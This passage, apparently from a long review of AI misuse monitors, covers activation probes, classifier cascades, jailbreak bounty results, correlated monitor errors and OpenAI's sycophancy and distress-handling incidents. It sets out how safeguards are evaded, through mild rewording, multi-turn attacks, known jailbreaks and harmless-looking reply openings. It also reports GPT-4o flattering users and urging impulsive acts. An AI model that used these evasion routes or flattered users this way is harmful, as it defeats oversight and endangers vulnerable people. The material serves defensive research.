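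Their cascade gave the language model the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain, and averaged the probe's score with the language model's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained for the task did as well reading only 40% of the texts as reading all of them.

A much weaker model, a one-billion-parameter Gemma trained for the same task, provided better evidence that the monitors make different errors. It performed worse than the probe, yet the two together did better than the probe alone, so the Gemma model must have avoided some of the probe's mistakes. But when the team only prompted the small Gemma model, without training it, the combination did much worse than the probe alone. No combination beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though some came close with a fraction of the compute.

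Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people a developer asks to attack its system. The team set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. At that setting, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as the Haiku classifier. The two combined let through fewer than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of language-model classifiers. The team chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks it tested on, which inflates the results. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

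The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores had with each other, even though all three monitors learned from largely the same data. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks, because the correlation covers every attack, including those that both catch easily. Two monitors can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few, such as mildly worded ones.

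A cascade gives up part of this benefit because the classifier never reads exchanges that the probe scores too low to pass on. But the loss can be small. On the recorded attacks, a probe backed by the Haiku classifier did better than the classifier did when it read every exchange, at about a hundredth of the cost.

### Long prompts and known attacks in Google's tests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to monitor for because people defending computer systems ask much the same questions as people attacking them. The main training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 conversations that turned malicious over several messages. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model.

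All the test sets differed from the training data in some way. The table gives results for two older kinds of probe, the probe the team selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor.

| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
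| Conversations over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

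The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, nearly all of them harmless code. Averaging the token scores over that much text hides a short harmful request. If 100 tokens score +10 each and 900,000 score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the amount of surrounding text matters much less.

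Keeping the highest score risks false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to score high by accident. Two related designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

The new design helped less with the other changes in input. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of the rewritten ones, about twice as many as Flash in each case. The probe missed far fewer publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than Flash did, which is another sign that the two make different errors. It still missed 2.4% of some 17,000 jailbreak prompts, or about 410. The only method in the study that missed less than 2% also flagged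 44% of harmless long prompts.

A missed prompt doesn't always lead to harm, since Gemini may still refuse the request. In a separate test, the team counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. 20% of attempts succeeded at first, and 26% after automated improvement. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

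Much of the miss rate results from how the team chose the probes' thresholds. They set each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on a separate set of prompts, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Because these weights apply to rates, the weight on a single error depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million prompts, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 prompts and one percentage point of misses is one attack. The weights then count one missed attack as heavily as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

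The team originally gave misses a weight of 1. With that weight, the selected type of probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of rewritten ones. They thought this was too many misses, so they raised the weight.

Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and lets Flash decide if the score is in between. This saves language-model calls, but nothing corrects a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold. That helps explain why the team gave so much weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

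The cascade had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The exact saving is unclear because Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same, those shares would put the cost at about a twelfth or a thirty-third of Flash's. The results support the claim that the cascade roughly matches Flash for far less money, but they don't show that it is more accurate, because the error bars overlap. The research informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

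### Anthropic's second generation under attack

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Some outputs look harmless without the prompt, so the second generation evaluates the prompt and output together. It checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

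To test each version, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
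|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with the probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost fell substantially, partly because newer models and better engineering made the second-stage classifier three times cheaper. The rest of the reduction came from the cascades.

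The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one or none would happen by chance almost half the time. The results don't establish that the probe made the system harder to break, though they suggest it didn't make it much easier. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems are more robust than the first generation, since the three together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds, and the systems guarded different models.

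In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got all eight answers past the production system at half the detail of an unguarded model. Such a method may still exist. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Even a successful attack can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the first generation cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

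Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original 2025 paper, which suggests a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction is only about a third when measured against their own rebuilt version of the first-generation system, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production system. A rate of 0.05% is low, but it still means 500 refusals in a million exchanges, and if only 100 of the million were truly harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be false alarms. The team also noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, so scientists may get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

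During development, bugs in the software around the classifiers also let attacks through, and a bug of this kind can disable both stages at once.

### How the designs differ, and what they leave out

| | McKenzie and colleagues | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | High-stakes conversations | Cyber misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
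| Layers the probe reads | Layer 31 of 80 | One, halfway through | All |
| Text it covers | The conversation | The user's input | The prompt and the reply so far |
| Cases for the language model | Those closest to the median score | Those between two thresholds | All those above one threshold |
| Final decision on those cases | Average of both scores | Language model alone | Weighted sum of both scores |

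Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as they removed layers from the probe. Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe on all layers. Storing a single layer's activations on disk let them try new designs quickly. Neither team's results show whether an all-layer probe would also work better on Google's million-token prompts, since Anthropic's comparison of probes stopped at 20,000 tokens.

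An input-only monitor can act before the model starts writing, but it cannot catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looks harmless. Anthropic's system can stop a reply partway through, though the user may already have read the beginning. McKenzie and colleagues escalate conversations with middle scores, but they would not recommend this rule for a real deployment, where the aim would be to send high-stakes conversations on for further checks.

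Each company's monitor covers a narrow band of severe misuse. Anthropic's weapons classifier does not cover requests for help with ransomware, and Google's cyber probe does not cover requests for a nerve agent. Neither team designed its monitor to flag harassment, petty fraud, flattery or a user in distress, or to detect misconduct by the model itself when it works as an agent. The adjustable Gemini filters do cover some milder material, such as hate speech, but hate speech and hacking are different kinds of harm, and a rising score for one does not predict the other.

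The high-stakes probe comes closest to a general measure of severity. To get clear labels, however, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and discarded texts rated 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. Their results therefore show how well the probe separates low-stakes texts from high-stakes ones, but not how well it works in the middle of the scale, where a monitor for mild cases and a monitor for severe ones would need to overlap.

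## Harmful requests in mild wording, and seven monitors that miss the same ones

A severe request in mild wording is hard to catch for any monitor that judges a text by how alarming it looks. Google's selected probe, for example, missed more than 40% of the attack prompts that another model had rewritten. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied how plainly a request was worded without changing what it asked for. The study also accounts for the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which most tests of monitors ignore. This matters because a monitor prevents a harmful answer only when the model would otherwise have given one.

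### The same request at three levels of explicitness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, covering harms such as violence, fraud, hacking and harassment. Each request appears in three versions. The indirect version only implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version names the harm outright. One of the three is the original text, and a language model wrote the other two.

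Two language models checked that all three versions contained the same request, and two people checked a sample of 100. The people agreed that the request was unchanged in at least 97% of the sample and picked out the indirect version as the least explicit more than 80% of the time. They had more trouble telling the direct version from the blunt one, so comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are the most reliable.

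The main target was Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google that anyone can download and run. Karne sent it each version of each request eight times and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect form, 71 in their direct form and 12 in their blunt form. For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt wording every time but answered a milder wording at least once.

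A milder question might get a milder answer, so Karne had each reply graded against the original request. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful reply to 297 of the 344 requests, and two people who read 200 of the replies rated nearly all of them harmful.

### How Karne compared the monitors

Karne set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and kept those thresholds for all three versions. Monitor A in the earlier example had the same false-positive rate.

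The main measure is recall on answered requests, which counts only the harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the rest, and a monitor flags only the 90 refused requests. The monitor's ordinary recall is 90%, but its recall on answered requests is zero, and it has stopped no harmful answers. This measure slightly understates a monitor's value, because a flag on a refused request can still help a developer notice an account that keeps making harmful requests.

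Four of the seven monitors are text guards, language models that label a request safe or unsafe from its text alone. They are OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The other three use Gemma's activations. They are a linear probe, an attention probe and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

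| Monitor | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Recall on refused requests, indirect | Recall on answered requests, indirect | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
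| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |

As the wording became blunter, all seven monitors flagged more requests and Gemma answered fewer. The best monitor missed 44% of the 344 requests, and the worst missed 93%. Most of the monitors look nearly perfect on blunt requests, but they added little there because Gemma rarely answered those requests.

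The flags from monitors that read activations overlapped most with Gemma's refusals. The attention probe flagged 45% of the indirect requests. If its misses had been unrelated to whether Gemma refused, it would have missed about 187 of the 340 requests that Gemma answered, but it missed about 265. The probe reads the same activations that Gemma uses to answer, which may be why it adds so little to Gemma's refusals.

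A monitor can miss most indirect requests and still usually score them higher than ordinary prompts. Given a random indirect request and a random ordinary prompt, the attention probe scored the harmful one higher 92% of the time. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a request is flagged only if it scores higher than about 99% of ordinary prompts, and most of the indirect ones did not. Lowering the threshold helps some monitors much more than others. At a 10% false-positive rate, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. That rate would produce 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

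A threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1% on one set of prompts may also give a higher rate on another. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of ordinary prompts in a second public collection. When Karne reset every monitor to a 1% false-positive rate on that collection, the best one missed 258 of the 344 instead of 153.

The pattern held for a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. It also held within each of the three test sets. To check whether Gemma was simply answering the less serious requests, Karne split the results into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text guards taken together caught refused requests more often than answered ones.

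### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that Gemma and the monitors all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. To test this, Karne averaged Gemma's activations over 100 harmful prompts and over 100 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The further a new prompt's activations lie in the direction of this difference, the higher its "harm reading". Karne measured the readings in standard deviations, based on how much ordinary prompts vary.

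Indirect requests that Gemma refused had an average reading of 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests, the reading fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the version Gemma answered, even though the request was the same. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this reading, so it flags many of the requests Gemma refuses and few of those it answers.

The text guards have no access to Gemma's activations, but a similar reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened. Karne then added the average shift from indirect to blunt wording to Qwen3Guard's activations, keeping the text of each request the same. The guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 91% with half the shift added and all of them with the full shift, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

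Repeating the experiment with a shift calculated only from harmless requests raised the figure to 96%, so blunt phrasing alone was enough to change the verdict. This is good evidence that wording affects Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but weaker evidence about the other monitors, because Karne ran the experiment on only one guard.

Besides being less explicit, the indirect versions tend to be longer, and they may use a hypothetical, a third person or a pretext. Some of the misses may come from that framing.

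### Stacking monitors with a fixed number of false alarms

Karne tested all 21 pairs of monitors in parallel. With both monitors at their original thresholds, the best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which together missed 108 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 requests at its original threshold and 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8% of ordinary prompts. The pair therefore caught eight more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone at the same false-alarm rate.

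The fairer comparison holds the pair to the same 1% false-positive rate as a single monitor, which requires raising both thresholds. WildGuard, for example, missed 221 requests at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 177 at 1%. At a combined rate of 1%, the best pair missed 163, and no pair that raised an alarm when either monitor flagged a request did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184, because each had to use an even stricter threshold.

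Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne attributes the failure of stacking to these shared misses, but they explain only part of it for the best pair. With the two monitors sharing a 1% allowance of false alarms, independent errors would have left 149 misses, hardly better than 153. The shared misses added another 14, but splitting the allowance had already removed most of the potential benefit.

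gpt-oss-safeguard came close to independence when paired with the attention probe or Latent Guard. This fits the idea that monitors should use different evidence, although some of the apparent independence may be noise. The threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard is so close to the top of its scale that tiny numerical differences changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests between runs. Karne used a majority vote of three runs to reduce the effect.

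Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133 requests when averaged. Cunningham and colleagues gained by averaging a probe with a language-model classifier, but those two monitors were about equally accurate. Karne's probes each missed over 100 more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard, so averaging their scores with its score may have made the result less accurate.

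### Estimating unseen cases from the overlap of two monitors

Karne knew that there were 344 requests to catch. A developer watching real traffic doesn't know the total, but can estimate it from the overlap in what two monitors catch. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then later catch 50 fish and find that 10 have marks. A fifth of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 500.

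If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers in the two catches and *m* is the number in both, the estimate is

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

For monitors, each catch is the set of harmful sessions that one monitor flags. Monitors A and B from the earlier example flag 90 and 80 of 100 harmful sessions. If their errors are independent, they flag 72 of the same sessions, and the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100, which is correct. If A also flags all 80 of the sessions that B flags, the estimate falls to 90, because it leaves out the ten sessions that both monitors miss.

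The following estimates are calculated from Karne's published counts at the original thresholds and do not appear in the paper. The paper describes its counts for single monitors and for pairs in slightly different terms, and this difference could affect at most the 60 requests that Gemma answered when they were worded directly. Karne compares the two counts directly, and the calculation does the same.

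| Pair | Caught by the first | Caught by the second | Caught by both | Estimated total (true total 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 167 | 191 | 122 | 261 |
| Attention probe and gpt-oss-safeguard | 85 | 191 | 48 | 338 |
| Attention probe and linear probe | 85 | 74 | 46 | 137 |

WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together caught 236 harmful requests. A developer who estimated the total at 261 would conclude that the pair had caught 90% and missed about 25. The pair actually caught 69% and missed 108. If the two monitors' errors were independent, about 93 requests would have been caught by both. The actual number was 122, and this extra overlap makes the estimated total too low.

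The two probes gave a much worse estimate because they read the same model's activations and learned from the same examples. Pairing the attention probe with gpt-oss-safeguard gave an estimate within 2% of the true total. But a developer who doesn't know the total can't be sure which of the three estimates to believe. The same calculation for all 21 pairs of monitors gave estimates from 115 to 340, all below 344.

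*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) has the same problem. It uses several detectors to estimate how much web text is AI-generated, but their misses were moderately correlated, so a statistical model that assumes they are independent tends to understate the amount. In one test, a commercial detector missed 36% of the texts that an open detector from the same developer missed, but only 4% of the texts that the open one caught.

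Capture-recapture is therefore more useful as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the total. It also requires both monitors to run on every case. In a cascade, the first monitor has already flagged everything the second one flags, so the formula just returns the first monitor's count. People would also have to review the flags from both monitors, since false alarms would distort the result.

### Correlated errors in other studies

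Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that monitors that approve or block an AI agent's actions can miss the same bad actions. The test used 1,119 written examples, 560 of them actions that a monitor should block. The five monitors were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent.

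Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(typical share missed by one)

The typical share is the geometric mean of the monitors' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, pairs of judges amounted to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge amounted to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. By this measure, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together amount to about 1.6 layers on Karne's 344 requests.

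Independence is only useful if the extra monitor is reasonably accurate. The rules missed 53% of the bad actions in a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover well, so adding them to a judge removed only about half of the judge's misses. Making one monitor more accurate can also fail to improve the whole set of monitors. Yang added a group of cloud rules that cut the rules' own misses by a fifth, but the judges together already caught every extra action these rules caught.

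Yang could not determine why the judges shared misses. About a third to three-fifths of the excess shared misses seemed to come from cases that were difficult for every monitor, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The examples did not include an attacker who adapts to the monitors, so the near-independence of rules and judges might not hold against one.

Language models share errors on other judging tasks as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a simple formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

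effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that none of model family, prompt style or training seed fully explained the shared errors. These panels did not look for dangerous requests, so the numbers may not apply to safety monitors, but they make it less likely that Karne's result is peculiar to those seven monitors.

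More accurate models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) discusses results showing that a varied set of monitors can beat a single monitor at about the same cost, but weak monitors often disagree simply because they make more mistakes.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, suggests counting sources of evidence instead of monitors' votes. In tests on payment approvals, a forged record fooled only the monitors that read it, so it was safer to require approval from monitors that read different records than from several that read the same one. There are fewer independent records to check for a chatbot prompt than for an invoice. For Karne's requests, the obvious other evidence is the model's reply.

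### Retraining a guard, and the cost in false alarms

A guard's verdict changes with a request's wording, so Karne tried to remove this effect by retraining Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data. Karne used 450 of the 647 requests for training and kept the other 197 for testing. After each retraining, Karne reset the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

The table gives recall on the indirect test requests that Gemma answered. It also gives false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless request that could confuse the guard, and average recall on 24 harmful test sets that Karne had not used for training.

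| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, harmful-sounding words | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
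| The same, with two further corrections | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly removed the blind spot, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Its training data had included indirect wording only in examples labelled unsafe. Adding harmless requests at all three levels removed most of these false alarms.

The guard still raised false alarms on harmless requests with words such as "kill", which programmers use for stopping a program. For the last row, the training also included harmless examples with such words and a penalty for moving the guard's scores on harmless text away from their original values. These changes halved the false alarms on such requests to 4.8%, still about twelve times the rate before retraining. An overall false-alarm rate of 1% can hide this because few ordinary prompts contain such words.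 The false alarms mainly affect the people who use them.

Developers often train guards on "hard negatives", safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Karne tried this more obvious correction, adding 1,350 hard negatives to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many of the hard negatives were worded indirectly, so the guard apparently learned that indirect wording means a request is safe.

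The gain on Karne's own test requests probably overstates what a developer would get in practice, because the same language model wrote the indirect versions for training and for testing. The rise from 44% to between 52% and 55% on other test sets is a better guide. Retraining Llama Guard 3 in the same way also closed most of its gap, but with worse side effects. After the last set of corrections, it flagged 13% of harmless requests that contained harmful-sounding words, up from 1.6%.

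### Reading the reply as well as the request

The study is a single preprint that covers single requests in English and two open-weight target models. No major developer is known to use any of the tested monitors in exactly this form. The study excludes 29 requests that the rewriting model refused to rephrase, most of them about biology, so it provides little evidence about the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect. It also counts a request as answered if one of eight tries succeeds, which fits a persistent user better than a casual one.

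All seven monitors judged the request before Gemma had written anything, which is the most important limit on comparing them. A monitor that also reads the reply can detect a refusal, and what was only implied in the request may be explicit in the reply.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much the reply adds to the prompt as evidence of harm. They collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven open-weight models. A language model labelled each reply as harmful or not, and people checked 1,050 of the labels. The harmful replies made up 3.7% of the total. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven, so a monitor that reads only the prompt cannot determine which models will reply harmfully.

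The monitors they tested included WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which Karne also used. They scored each monitor by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036 on their test set.

| Monitor | Prompt only | Prompt and reply |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, not retrained | 0.041 | 0.615 |
| Llama Guard 3, not retrained | 0.037 | 0.252 |
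| Llama Guard 3, retrained on their data | 0.052 | 0.885 |

With only the prompt, the untrained guards were little better than chance at predicting a harmful reply. Reading the reply helped a great deal. After about 30% of the reply, the five retrained monitors in the study had reached about 85% to 95% of their final scores, so a developer could stop many harmful replies early. However, an attacker could ask the model to begin with something harmless.

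Much of this gain may come from recognising refusals, because nearly all the replies to malicious prompts were safe. Recognising refusals is useful, but it is easier than recognising harm in a reply that keeps the mild tone of the request, such as a story containing working instructions. Mishra and colleagues did not vary the explicitness of their prompts, and they scored replies at fixed lengths instead of running a monitor that stops them. The natural next test would be to run the same guards on Gemma's replies to the 344 requests, which Karne has kept out of the public release but offers to researchers who ask.

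## Sycophancy and user distress in ChatGPT, where harm builds up gradually

Each of Karne's requests was harmful on its own, however mildly worded, but a long personal conversation with a chatbot may contain no single harmful message. A model that praises a bad idea once does little damage, but weeks of agreement can strengthen a delusion or leave a suicidal user more isolated. OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of its trouble with this kind of harm in ChatGPT, first with a flattering model that it released despite its testers' doubts, and then with its handling of users in distress.

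### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them when it shouldn't. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

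The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. The last was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

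| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, with no specific test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions, informally called "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off and worried about tone and style, but did not name sycophancy |
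| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor tie-breaker because users' ratings had helped to train the model and also counted towards the test result. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model gets better ratings in both training and the test. A larger test would have given the same answer with more confidence. The testers were the only monitor with a different kind of evidence, because they judged the model against OpenAI's written standards for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

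Monitoring after the release worked faster. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The change in the model's behaviour was sudden and affected everyone at once, which probably made it easier to notice than a slow drift.

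OpenAI had no threshold at which testers' unease would stop a release, so a good A/B result could outweigh it. But a threshold is only useful if someone knows how often it would raise a false alarm, and OpenAI has not said how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. If testers had vague doubts about most of them, a rule that any doubt blocks a release would have blocked most of them too. The testers also had not identified the fault. Their unease would have been more useful as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a targeted test of the model's behaviour, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process.

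OpenAI has since added one. It also made personality, reliability, hallucination and deception possible grounds for blocking a launch, and committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when an A/B test looks good. The new policy does not specify how much unease is enough to block a launch, so the decision is still a matter of judgement.

### How OpenAI detects distress, and how common it is

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users with support and the number of a crisis line. Separate classifiers check the model's responses and block those that break its safety rules. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) acknowledged weaknesses in both layers. The classifiers had let through some responses they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated the severity of the content, and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. The effect of the model's training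 could also weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke the safety rules many messages later. The classifiers therefore had more to catch in long conversations, where the user might be in the most trouble.

A lower threshold helps when a message's score is slightly too low, but does much less when the message doesn't look harmful at all. OpenAI gave the example of a user who cheerfully says he can drive around the clock because he realised he is invincible after two nights without sleep. ChatGPT might take this as playful and encourage him.

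OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common such conversations were. It also tested an updated GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the first two categories below and on a further set for the third. The last two columns give the share of responses that followed OpenAI's guidelines.

| Signs of | Users in a week | Messages | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
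|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, so the rows can't be added up.

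Even these small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom would be about 1.35 million people. Suppose OpenAI screened all its users each week with monitor A from the earlier example, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about nine million. Checking the flags at five minutes each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

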